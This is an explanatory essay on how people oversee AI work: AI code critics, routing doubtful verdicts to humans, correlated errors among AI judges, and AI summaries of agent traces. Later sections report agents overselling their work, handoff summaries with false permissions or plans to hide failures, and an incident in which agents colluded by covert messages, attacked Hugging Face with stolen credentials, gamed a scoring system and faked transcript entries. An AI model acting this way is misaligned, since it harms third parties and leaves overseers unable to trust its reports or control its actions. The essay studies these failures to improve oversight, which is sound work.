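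When bugs had been inserted into code, CriticGPT caught substantially more of them than human reviewers did, and raters preferred AI-written critiques to human ones more than 80 percent of the time. They preferred the AI critiques 63 percent of the time for bugs that ChatGPT had made itself. The human reviewers were contractors from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers. They had a median of five years' experience in Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and partly because they sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge, such as how a particular code library works. The researchers acknowledge that better programmers could probably have beaten CriticGPT.

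The critic also reported nonexistent bugs and made trivial complaints, and longer critiques contained more of both. To manage the trade-off between catching real bugs and reporting false ones, the researchers generated 28 critiques of each answer and chose the one with the highest sum of a quality score and a bonus for each problem it raised. A larger bonus led to longer critiques that caught more real bugs but also reported more false ones, and no setting avoided this trade-off.

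When contractors started from CriticGPT's draft, their critiques were more comprehensive than those they wrote alone and included fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own. They caught about as many real bugs as CriticGPT did by itself. They often deleted its comments but less often added any, so their main contribution was to filter out false alarms. A contractor can do this by running the code, but a reviewer who cannot test a criticism has to accept or reject it without checking.

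In the 64-claim report, the reviewer can check 24 claims in 240 minutes. Suppose a critic flags the wrong figure, the specialist mistake, the two contradictory claims and 12 sound claims. Checking all 16 takes 160 minutes, and the reviewer confirms the wrong figure and the contradiction, a big improvement on picking claims at random. If the critic flags 40 claims, the reviewer can check only 24, and the chance of reaching the wrong figure falls to 60 percent. In both cases, the reviewer can't confirm the specialist mistake and has only the critic's flag to go on. When three flags in four are false, rejecting a claim just because it was flagged would usually be a mistake.

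### Critics in everyday use

Critics have since become ordinary tools for reviewing code, but they still report faults that don't exist. *CR-Bench* (2026) describes a trade-off among AI code reviewers between missing serious flaws and flooding developers with unhelpful comments. According to *CRJudgeBench* (2026), a study of 31,073 comments by one commercial tool found that developers rejected 56.3 percent of them. Their main reasons were false alarms, redundant or irrelevant suggestions, and comments based on a misunderstanding of what the developer was trying to do. Rejection does not prove that a comment was wrong, since a hurried developer may dismiss a good one. But if the developers were mostly right, more than half of the comments wasted their time.

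AI critics have improved quickly at finding real bugs. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the five most important findings from an agent using Claude Opus 5 covered 71.9 percent of known bugs, compared with 47.7 percent for one using the older Claude Opus 4.6. Agents did worse on large industrial codebases. Human reviewers had caught exactly half of the bugs, because the researchers built the test from equal numbers of bugs that people found before the code was merged and bugs discovered later. The researchers estimate that people and the best agent together would catch 82.1 percent.

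The 82.1 percent figure is the most that this combination could achieve, not an observed result. It assumes that human reviewers would still find every bug they found without an agent and would accept every correct finding from the agent. If reviewers overrely on the agent and stop looking for bugs themselves, the total falls to the agent's 71.9 percent. If they underrely on it and reject good comments along with the bad, the total falls further.

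OpenAI has tried to improve the trade-off by letting its code reviewer see the entire codebase and run the code. According to a post on the company's alignment blog, the reviewer then found more real bugs and raised fewer false alarms. OpenAI still chose to show developers only comments that were very likely to be useful, which meant missing some bugs. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that the system reviews every internal pull request and that over 80 percent of developers' reactions to it are positive. Positive reactions suggest that the comments don't waste people's time, but they can't reveal bugs that both the developer and the reviewer missed.

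Trębacz, who also worked on CriticGPT, mentions two new risks: developers may rely on the reviewer too much, and models may learn to satisfy its checks without writing good code. The reviewer is part of the same model that writes code for OpenAI's engineers. If it misses the same kinds of bugs that the model introduces, a review that finds nothing wrong is weak evidence that those bugs are absent, and they are the ones a developer most needs help with.

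AI reviews of scientific papers have the same strengths and weaknesses. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, that provided AI reviews alongside human ones. Survey respondents rated the AI reviews better than the human ones at finding technical errors and at raising points nobody had considered. They also thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasize minor issues and to contain technical errors. Nearly half agreed that the AI review had overlooked something a human reviewer would probably have caught, while 14 percent disagreed.

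A critique can also make reviewers less independent of each other. In a test in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same AI-written critique of a paper and then rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The conference's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people are too few to prove anything, and the closer agreement could mean that the critique was right. But if the critique pulled their ratings together, the four ratings provide little more information than one.

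One way to protect independence is to have reviewers reach their own judgement before they see the assistant's. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which this reduced overreliance. But reviewing once without help gives up much of the time an assistant might save. The method is also better suited to reviewers who know something about the subject. A non-specialist judging the specialist claim in the 64-claim report would only be guessing.

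## Letting an AI check first and sending people the doubtful cases

Routing reduces the number of items people have to judge. An AI judges every item and gives each verdict a confidence score. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the verdict stands, and otherwise a person decides. An AI assistant, by contrast, leaves the reviewer with as many items to judge as before, and the assistants that Google DeepMind tested made raters slower.

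Sending people the doubtful cases works only if the checking AI is less confident when it is wrong. Otherwise, it will send them the wrong cases. Its mistakes must also differ from those of the system whose work it checks. If both systems treat the same false claim as true, the checker will be confident about it, and no person will see it.

### When to hand a case to a person

A well-calibrated AI is right about 62 percent of the time when its confidence is 62 percent. If people would be right on 71 percent of the same items, people should judge those items. At 95 percent confidence, people would have to be right more than 95 percent of the time to be worth asking. The best threshold is the confidence level at which the AI and people are equally accurate, and it moves whenever either improves.

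An AI's confidence scores must be calibrated and must also separate right verdicts from wrong ones. An AI that is right 88 percent of the time and reports 88 percent confidence on every item is perfectly calibrated, but people can't use its scores to choose which items to check. The usual measure of this separation is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for scores that are no better than chance.

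In the 64-claim report, the AI could check every claim and pass the 24 least certain ones to the reviewer, who has time for only that many. With an AUROC of 0.5, the wrong figure is among them 37.5 percent of the time, the same as if the reviewer picked claims at random. With an AUROC of 0.81, the chance is about 80 percent, assuming that the scores of right and wrong claims follow bell curves of equal width. Routing does little for the other two errors. This reviewer can't judge the specialist mistake, and checking claims one at a time gives no sign that either half of the contradiction is wrong.

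### The errors above the threshold

Jain and colleagues also tested routing on their 1,918 chatbot sentences. The majority vote of online raters working without help was right on 80.6 percent of the sentences, against 87.7 percent for the AI fact-checker alone. The researchers then kept the AI's verdict wherever its confidence was above 62 percent and gave people the other 280 sentences. People were right on 71.3 percent of those and the AI on 60.5 percent, so routing raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent. When the raters saw search results and selected quotes, overall accuracy reached 91.3 percent.

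The table converts these percentages into numbers of wrong verdicts, including both missed errors and false alarms. The counts are calculated from the reported accuracies, so they may be off by one or two.

| Who judges the 280 doubtful sentences | Wrong verdicts on the 280 | Wrong verdicts on the other 1,638 | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | 111 | 125 | 87.7% |
| People without help | 80 | 125 | 89.3% |
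| People with search results and quotes | 43 | 125 | 91.3% |
| People who never make a mistake | 0 | 125 | 93.5% |

About 125 of the AI's roughly 236 errors are in sentences above the threshold, which nobody checks. The AI is wrong on about one in 13 of these sentences. Better raters or better assistance can reduce only the errors in the sentences sent to people, so this arrangement can never exceed 93.5 percent accuracy.

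A higher threshold would send people more of those errors, but also many sentences on which the AI does better than they do. At 75 percent confidence, they would receive 611 sentences, more than twice as many. Sending the doubtful sentences to unaided raters beat the AI alone only at thresholds below 74 percent.

Some of the 125 errors have high scores because the AI's confidence measures only how often its repeated runs agree. This detects mistakes that the model makes only some of the time, but if it makes the same mistake in every run, its confidence is 100 percent. Majority voting among copies of one model fails for the same reason. People could check a random sample of the confident verdicts to estimate how common such errors are. A 5 percent sample would contain 82 sentences and about six errors, which is enough for a rough estimate, but nearly all the errors would remain.

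Rating all 1,918 sentences at the first experiment's pace, with about 5.5 ratings each, would take roughly 420 hours, while rating only the 280 doubtful ones takes about 61. Those 61 hours lead to about 31 fewer errors than using the AI alone, or one fewer for every two hours.

The gains are probably somewhat smaller than they look. Jain and colleagues chose the 62 percent threshold on the same sentences they used to report the result, and they acknowledge that they should have used separate data. Raters from earlier rounds could also join the experiment with quotes, and raters improved with practice. In a later round, individual raters without help were right on 82.7 percent of all sentences, up from 75.1 percent in the first round, and routing the doubtful sentences to them gave 90.3 percent accuracy. Quotes no longer helped by then, so practice may explain part of the difference between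 89.3 and 91.3 percent.

### Confidence that does not track mistakes

Routing helped much less when Xu and colleagues tried it on a wider range of tasks. They used 40 percent of their questions to set the thresholds and tested on the other 952, which avoids the problem in the DeepMind experiment. GPT-5 mini was right on 68.9 percent of the test questions, the majority of participants on 49.9 percent, and the best routing rule on 69.3 percent. The gain of 0.4 points amounts to four questions, three of them from FACTS Search, where people did better than the AI on facts they could find with a single search. Xu and colleagues calculate that their study had only about a 5 percent chance of detecting a gain this small.

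One reason is that there was little to gain. The AI was wrong and the majority of participants right on only 8.9 percent of the questions, so even a perfect rule for choosing between them would have reached only about 78 percent accuracy. Questions that were hard for the AI were often hard for people too. If people's mistakes had been unrelated to the AI's, they would have been right on about half of the questions it got wrong, or 15.5 percent of all questions.

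The other reason is that the routing rules could not find the questions where people would have helped. They left between 93 and 99 percent of questions with the AI. On the 122 low-confidence questions that Xu and colleagues also used to test subtasks and suggestions, a rule that always picked the better of the human and AI answers would have got 65 right, compared with 43 for people alone and 46 for the AI alone.

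The AI's confidence was least useful for detecting deception. Xu and colleagues compared 39 ways of calculating it. The best had an AUROC of 0.81 on the whole benchmark, but on the 306 transcripts that test for deception, all 39 scored about 0.50, which is no better than chance. A formula can correct an overconfident 95 percent to a more accurate 80 percent, but if right and wrong verdicts have the same range of scores, adjusting the scores cannot separate them. The problem was worst in transcripts of agents that may have been carrying out a secret harmful task, where the AI's judgements were right only 59.4 percent of the time although its confidence stayed high.

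Routing also had the most to offer on these tasks, since people and the AI tended to make different mistakes. In transcripts where an AI tutor tried to manipulate a user, people were better at noticing the social pressure and the AI was better at noticing technical threats. Overall, people judged 83.3 percent of those transcripts correctly, slightly more than the AI's 81.7 percent. A routing system would have to use some signal other than the AI's confidence to choose which transcripts people see.

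These results all come from one small model and participants without specialist knowledge, so experts might add more. But routing is usually meant to save experts' time.

### Mistakes that author and checker share

Suppose 10 percent of the claims in a batch of 1,000 are wrong. A checker that misses 20 percent of wrong claims lets 20 through, or 2 percent of the batch. One that shares the author's blind spots and misses 70 percent lets 70 through, or 7 percent. If neither raises false alarms, people receive 80 flagged claims from the first checker and 30 from the second. Someone who counted only flags would wrongly conclude that the second checker had reviewed better work.

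A checker's miss rate on one author's work may therefore be a poor guide to its miss rate on another's. A developer could measure a miss rate of 20 percent on errors from a mixture of systems, then use the checker on work by a model closely related to it, where the miss rate is closer to 70 percent.

The most direct evidence on shared mistakes comes from multiple-choice questions, where it is easy to see whether two models give the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed answers from 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models on the first leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the second, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42 percent and about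 13 percent.

These percentages are not miss rates. A checker that works out its own answer and compares it with the author's misses an error only if it gives the same wrong answer. If it is wrong on half of the questions that the author gets wrong, and picks the author's answer in 60 percent of those cases, it misses 30 percent of the author's errors. If it instead chose at random among three wrong answers, it would miss about 17 percent.

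Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, by 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. A shared architecture added another 8 points on the second. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even when their developers and architectures differed. In Kim and colleagues' regression, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average choose the same wrong answer about 13 points more often on the first leaderboard and 5 points more often on the second.

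Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that removes agreement due to chance. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. The basic form of the measure is

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

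so two such models that agree in this way on 91 percent of questions score (0.91 − 0.82)/0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined it to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to use the probability each model gives to every option. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate the models, the more alike their mistakes were.

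Strong models may make similar mistakes because they fail only on hard questions, which may have one especially tempting wrong answer. But Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose only slightly with difficulty, too little to explain the trend. Mistakes in the answer key could also contribute, since strong models would all be marked wrong for the same right answer. Both studies used models from around 2024 or earlier, and answering multiple-choice questions is very different from checking a report or a code change.

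When Goel and colleagues asked nine models to judge free-text answers without an answer key, all nine gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family judged 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers to be correct, and 67 percent of those from a much larger Meta model. On the multiple-choice version, which had an answer key, the small Qwen model scored 41 percent and Meta's model 51 percent. The link between similarity and higher marks is a correlation, and the researchers say that establishing a cause would require a way of making a model less similar without making it worse.

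*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) also found correlated errors in models from different companies. It compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and the correlation between their errors averaged 0.77. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is rough. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, because a surprising event makes everyone wrong in the same direction.

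Using a panel of AI checkers reduces the problem less than the size of the panel suggests. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of r, the panel is worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation among nine AI judges was 0.39, so they were worth about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never bring the total above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. A person who trusted unanimous verdicts would have accepted all 51, though in some of them the answer key may have been at fault.

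The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were worth about 3.5 independent judges. Using different model families, prompts or training runs did not remove the shared errors. On one dataset, errors were clearly more correlated within model families than across them, but the full panel was still worth only about 3.4 independent judges.

### A checker from another developer

Even so, a checker from another model family is usually better than the author checking its own work. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) had 37 models answer problems from nine benchmarks and check one another's answers. It considers a system that keeps producing answers until the checker accepts one, so that in the long run its accuracy equals the share of accepted answers that are right. The paper defines the verifier gain as the improvement over the author's unaided accuracy.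 In the batch of 1,000 claims, the checker that misses 20 percent of errors raises accuracy from 90 to 97.8 percent, a gain of 7.8 points. The one that misses 70 percent raises it to 92.8 percent, a gain of 2.8 points.

Among the most capable models Lu and colleagues tested, gains from checking were largest when the checker came from a different family, smaller within a family and very small when a model checked itself. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and other models in their family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Lu and colleagues suspect that newer models gain little from a separate self-check because they already check themselves while answering. They found phrases such as "let me check" in 96 percent of answers from one recent family and in only 1 to 2 percent of those from two older ones.

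This result is probably compatible with the finding that strong models from different developers make increasingly similar mistakes, though the two seem to conflict. Lu and colleagues averaged over all the models whose work a checker judged, including much weaker ones, and a strong model can easily catch a weak model's errors. Similarity matters more when the two models are equally capable, as they will be when a developer uses a competitor's newest model to check its own. Their model families also don't match developers exactly, since they count the version of a model before its final training as a separate family from the finished one.

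In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them. Every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of other models, even after the analysis adjusted for how lenient each model was as a checker and how convincing its errors were.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) is the closest test to an ordinary review. It used 30 code modules, tutorials and presentation scripts, apparently all written by Claude Opus 4.6, with five errors planted in each. The reviewers were the same model in a fresh session, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7 percent of the 150 errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7 percent.

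But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from adding a stronger reviewer rather than from using a different developer's model. The lightweight Gemini model did no better than the model that wrote the work, so coming from a different developer did not make up for its weaker ability. Song's study is a single-author preprint, and the raw output of the same-model reviews no longer exists. The errors were also planted. A second copy of a model tends to miss the model's own mistakes because it shares the same false beliefs and oversights, but it is not especially likely to miss errors that someone else inserted. The experiment may therefore understate how much a second developer's model helps with real mistakes.

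A checker built on the same model can still catch errors without being more capable than the author, as *VeriHarness* (2026) explains. It can compare several attempts at the same task and investigate where they differ, check one claim at a time, look up a source or redo a calculation, and follow checklists that people wrote after earlier failures. Running a calculation on a computer gives the right total even if the model had guessed wrong. Comparing attempts is less reliable because it misses errors that appear in every attempt.

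DeepMind's fact-checker had some of these advantages. It could look up evidence on the web, but it was a version of Gemini judging sentences Gemini had written. The experiment did not include a checker from another developer, so it cannot show how many of the 125 confident errors came from false information both models had learned.

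## Summaries that save the reviewer time

Besides routing fewer items to people, a system can give them less to read about each one by summarizing it. An AI agent's trace can run to hundreds of steps and screenshots, and a reviewer overseeing several agents will rarely read it all. So an AI summarizes the trace, and the reviewer accepts or rejects the work after reading the summary.

A summary saves the reviewer time without harm only if it keeps the detail that would have made the reviewer object. The AI has to choose what to keep before anyone knows which detail that is.

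### How an error drops out of a summary

The simplest way a summary can mislead a reviewer is by omission. Suppose an agent looks up a price on two websites, finds two different figures and reports only one. Every sentence in its summary is true, and the reviewer has no reason to suspect a conflict.

A summary that smooths over gaps in an agent's work can make a guess look like a finding. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked people to use a web-browsing agent to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six attempts the agent could not find the youth ticket price, so it estimated one and carried on. Only half of the people affected noticed the estimate.

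A summary can also report what an agent intended instead of what it did. In the same study, one participant added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The agent's log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two.

A careful reader can sometimes spot an omission in a summary, such as a missing step. But a guess stated as fact, or a claim about an action that never happened, reads just like a true statement, so the reviewer can catch it only by checking something other than the summary.

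The losses grow when an AI summarises other summaries. If each level keeps a given detail with probability 0.9, the chance that the detail remains after three levels is 0.9³, about 0.73. Three rounds of combining were normal in OpenAI's book-summary study. A reviewer needs two details to find the contradiction in the 64-claim report, and both remain after three levels only 53 percent of the time. The 0.9 figure may be too high for the details a reviewer needs, since the sign of an error may be only a caveat or one odd step.

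A summary also changes how reviewers spend their time. Suppose an AI shortens the 64-claim report to 16 claims, chosen without regard to which are wrong. The reviewer can check all 16 in 160 minutes, with a 25 percent chance that the wrong figure is among them. Checking 24 random claims from the full report would take 240 minutes and raise that chance to 37.5 percent. The reviewer with the summary could match this by spending the other 80 minutes on eight of the omitted claims, but may well feel finished after checking the whole summary. The summary is worth having if it picks out the claims the conclusion depends on most, because errors in those do the most harm.

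### Three studies of a web-browsing agent

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, ran three studies to find out which kind of summary helps people catch an agent's mistakes. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company. Eight people took part in both of the first two, so there were 28 participants in total.

The agent, Magentic-UI, operates a web browser and writes code. Its interface shows the plan, every action, a summary of each group of actions, and screenshots. In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could change the plan, take over the browser or try again. Excluding attempts that timed out or hit technical faults, the person and the agent together got the wrong result in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten to collect tuna recipes from a website, and ten of twelve to answer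 the aquarium question.

The researchers marked these answers generously. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and only three participants noticed. Two noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. The agent had prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but trusted it anyway. Participants complained that the text and screenshots were long and repetitive, and hard to follow again after looking away. But everyone had the same display, so we can't tell from this study how many of the mistakes a better display would have prevented.

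The second study compared three shorter displays. A flowchart showed the agent's steps. A short text explained the answer, with phrases that linked to screenshots. A list showed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, and the assumptions the agent had made. The full trace was always available. Participants judged whether the agent's answers to finished tasks were correct. The counts in the table are calculated from the reported percentages.

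| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with linked citations | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

People judged both right and wrong answers most accurately with the list, so it did more than make them suspicious. But they made only six more correct judgements with the list than with the flowchart, and each display had its own set of tasks, only two of which had wrong answers. One unusually easy task could account for most of the difference.

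The list also took longest. If half of the answers are wrong, the reported times and accuracies imply that a reviewer catches about 2.3 errors an hour with the list, 2.2 with the linked text and 1.9 with the flowchart. On these figures, most of the list's advantage over the linked text disappears when reviewers spend the same amount of time, though participants were thinking aloud, which slows everyone down.

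Participants' explanations suggest why the flowchart did badly. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable, or that they would have taken a similar approach. A flowchart makes the process easy to follow but doesn't show how well the agent carried out each step, and in these tasks the mistake was often in the execution. Others pointed to the presence of supporting evidence, though several had not opened all the screenshots. Participants ranked the full trace last for general preference but first for checking an answer.

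### Faster, more confident and no better at catching errors

For the third study, the researchers combined the best features into one interface. It kept the full trace and added the list, highlighted passages, and links from each requirement to the matching step and website. A green tick marked a requirement as met, a yellow question mark as unknown, and a red cross as contradicted. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the original, and half the answers in each set were wrong.

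The researchers report the results as Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s

where M₁ is the average with the new interface, M₂ is the average with the old one, s is the standard deviation of the measurements and J is a correction, slightly below 1, for small samples. When people correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took 271 seconds on average with the old interface and 230 with the new. The standard deviation was about 62 seconds and J was about 0.97, so g is −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

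This figure covers only the errors that people caught. Across all answers, the average time fell from 233 to 221 seconds, about 5 percent (g = −0.29). Twelve people are too few to estimate either effect precisely. The 95 percent confidence interval (the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well) runs from −1.54 to 0.12 for the caught errors and from −1.95 to 1.26 overall, so both include zero, meaning no effect.

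With the new interface, accuracy rose from 35 to 37 correct judgements out of 48 (g = 0.18). The reported averages show that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. The whole gain came from two fewer false alarms, which could easily be luck.

The new interface did change how confident participants felt. On a scale from 1 to 7, the confidence of participants who had accepted a wrong answer averaged 3.64 with the old interface and 4.82 with the new one (g = 0.85, interval 0.01 to 1.88). For participants who had rightly accepted a correct answer, it averaged 5.05 with the old interface and 4.71 with the new one. Low confidence was therefore a useful hint that an approval might be mistaken with the old interface, but not with the new one. Rechecking reviewers' least confident approvals would no longer have helped an organisation find errors, although these averages rest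 on only 11 missed errors per interface.

The green ticks may be part of the cause. The researchers prepared the lists by hand from the agent's own account of its work, so requirements the agent wrongly claimed to have met also got a tick. A working system that relied on the agent's account would do the same. Participants also tended to check what was easy to verify, such as arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and to miss errors elsewhere.

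Many participants used the browser to redo the task themselves, which probably made the results from the two interfaces more similar. Several said they wouldn't put in that much effort in everyday work. A reviewer who relied on the display alone might gain more from the list than these participants did, or be misled by it more often.

### When the agent writes its own summary

In those studies, people wrote the summaries from the agent's account. Agents also write summaries themselves, which lets the system under review control what its reviewer learns about it. Redwood Research's 2026 essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that AI agents oversell their work. The evidence is the impressions of one researcher and people he spoke to. He thinks the problem is more common and more visible on the hard-to-check tasks he tends to give agents, which are also the tasks where a reviewer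 would most like to rely on a summary.

Some of these summaries are for the agent itself. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent on a long task periodically writes a summary, drops most of the earlier record and continues from the summary. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, studied how often these handoff summaries get permissions wrong. The tasks included merging customer records, publishing reports and changing code. For each task, a ledger outside the model recorded which actions were allowed, which were forbidden and which needed approval. After the handoff, the agent saw only its standing instructions and the summary, not the user's original request.

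On new versions of the tasks, 1.2 percent of the summaries by Qwen3-8B, a small model, contained a restriction that the record did not support, and 0.1 percent contained an unsupported permission. For gpt-oss-20b, another small model, the figures were 2.4 and 1.3 percent. In one case, a colleague approved renaming a folder and later withdrew the approval. The summary mentioned the approval but not the withdrawal, and the agent renamed the folder in two of four runs.

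These rates are probably too low. A program first flagged suspicious summaries, and two copies of a Claude model then read only the flagged ones. The copies agreed closely, as expected from copies of the same model. When Chu read 60 items without seeing the AI labels, he confirmed 6 of the 7 that the AI readers had confirmed and 12 that they had not.

An unsupported permission can lead to an action that nobody approved. To measure this, Chu restored each task to the moment of the handoff and reran the agent several times. Replacing the false permission with neutral filler cut unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 of 120 runs, and there were none when the agent had the full history instead of a summary. Chu pooled these runs only after seeing the first results. In a later set the reduction was smaller, from 17 to 11 of 48, but unauthorised actions fell every time.

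Even a low error rate matters on a long task. If 1.3 percent of summaries contain a false permission and an agent summarises its work 20 times, the chance of at least one false permission is about 23 percent. This calculation assumes the mistakes are unrelated, but Chu found that they clustered in a few kinds of task.

Unsupported restrictions waste the reviewer's time, because the agent stops to ask for approval it doesn't need. The experiments showed less clearly how much the summaries contributed. In Chu's preplanned main test, removing the false restriction lowered the number of runs with an approval request only from 126 to 119 of 148, a difference that chance could easily explain. Many of these agents had already asked to act on the wrong target and been refused, so even without the restriction they did not know which target was allowed.

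According to Chu, OpenAI found a more worrying kind of handoff summary while training its own models, one that contained instructions to hide failures and to invent missing data without disclosing it. OpenAI flagged 2.15 percent of one model's summaries and 0.27 percent of another's, and says that better grading lowered the rate in later training. The findings show that handoff summaries can contain plans to deceive, which a reviewer who reads only the finished work would not see. The figures don't confirm Chu's rates, because they come from training runs and count a different fault. Chu also cites a test in which an AI coding agent, told to misbehave, could put false facts into its handoff summaries because no monitor was checking them.

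### Summaries of thousands of conversations

Developers also use AI summaries to monitor what their models do across many conversations. No person could read them all, so developers must choose between an AI's summary and a small sample.

In 2025, Anthropic assessed OpenAI models partly with an agent built on Claude that produced thousands of simulated conversations. The researchers judged the results from Claude's summaries and their own reading. OpenAI has described a similar method for real ChatGPT conversations, limited to users whose settings allow it. AI judges look for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse and consider whether ChatGPT did anything wrong that might have caused it. The system then groups the results into common themes.

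A person reading this kind of overview sees only what earlier steps selected. The first step finds problems that upset users, so it is likely to miss a false answer that leaves someone satisfied. OpenAI treats mood only as a way to choose conversations for closer inspection. The grouping step then favours common problems. Suppose one theme covers 300 conversations, and 30 of them share a serious fault that the theme's title doesn't mention. A reviewer who reads only the title won't learn of the fault, while one who reads ten of the conversations at random has about a 65 percent chance of seeing it.

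Reading some raw conversations that fit none of the themes is therefore worth the time, though it is a poor way to find rare faults. If 1.3 percent of conversations contain a fault, a random sample of 100 has about a 27 percent chance of including none of them.

### Reading the logs of 1,200 agents

The largest public test of using AI summaries to investigate other AIs followed the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software vulnerabilities. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they found a way to leave each other messages. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

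METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days in all. They had the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long. Even if each transcript were only one million tokens, or very roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 65,000 hours to read them all. The investigators relied instead on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These agents often managed trees of further agents that read the transcripts and reported back. The investigators used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided.

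The reports ran to well over a thousand pages. At two minutes a page, one person would need more than 33 hours to read them, so the reports needed summarising even though they were already summaries.

METR describes every kind of error that summaries produce. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents often failed to highlight the most important findings.

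The analysis agents also softened what they read, because GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent in the transcript. One attacking agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to check, it suggested that the first had been too harsh, since the other agents on the message board had approved the change. Half of the unsupported permissions that Chu traced similarly came from comments by people with no authority to approve anything.

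A second reader of the same kind therefore gave no protection here. GPT-5.6 Sol had also made up about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. METR found no sign that its analysis agents had lied, but was not confident it would have noticed.

Ryan Greenblatt, the contractor from Redwood Research, did most of the transcript analysis. He wrote on X that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". He also said that the investigators missed parts of the story they now consider central until almost the end. The choice of transcripts was partly to blame. On the first two visits they worked with about 285, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. On the third they received 1,196 from agents that had used the message board. They learned only then how the agents had divided up their larger project of tricking the test's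 scoring system, and that some had faked entries in their own transcripts. They also learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of a project, was the name of an agent.

The investigators could check some things without trusting any summary. To find out how complete their material was, they drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They estimated that they had a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the message board. This check could not show whether the analysis agents had described the material fairly.

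METR believes that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' mistakes, but also says that the investigation would have been completely infeasible without the agents in the time available. Both claims are plausible. The agents were useful for finding faked entries, for example, which appeared in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts. Three people reading at random would have struggled to estimate that share. Greenblatt concludes that AI agents' activity is becoming harder to understand faster than better AI helps people to understand it. That is an expert's judgement from one difficult case, which he thinks was easier in some respects than future ones will be, because these agents reasoned in ordinary language.

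### Links, assumptions and missing results

The most common remedy is to link each statement in a summary to its source. Links deal well with smoothing, because a reviewer who doubts a ticket price can open the page and check it. Links can't reveal an omission, because information left out of the summary has no link. A participant in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study pointed out that citations also confine the reviewer to the path the agent took, when other websites might give a different answer.

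Links to the outside world, such as the shop's cart or the aquarium's price page, are harder for an agent to get wrong than links to its own records. A link to the agent's log would have confirmed the three items in the cart, and a link to a faked transcript entry would confirm whatever the agent had faked. The final interface in the Microsoft studies included links to live websites, and participants valued them. METR had less to rely on. It asked its analysis agents to support their arguments with evidence, but short transcript extracts were hard to interpret without a lot of context.

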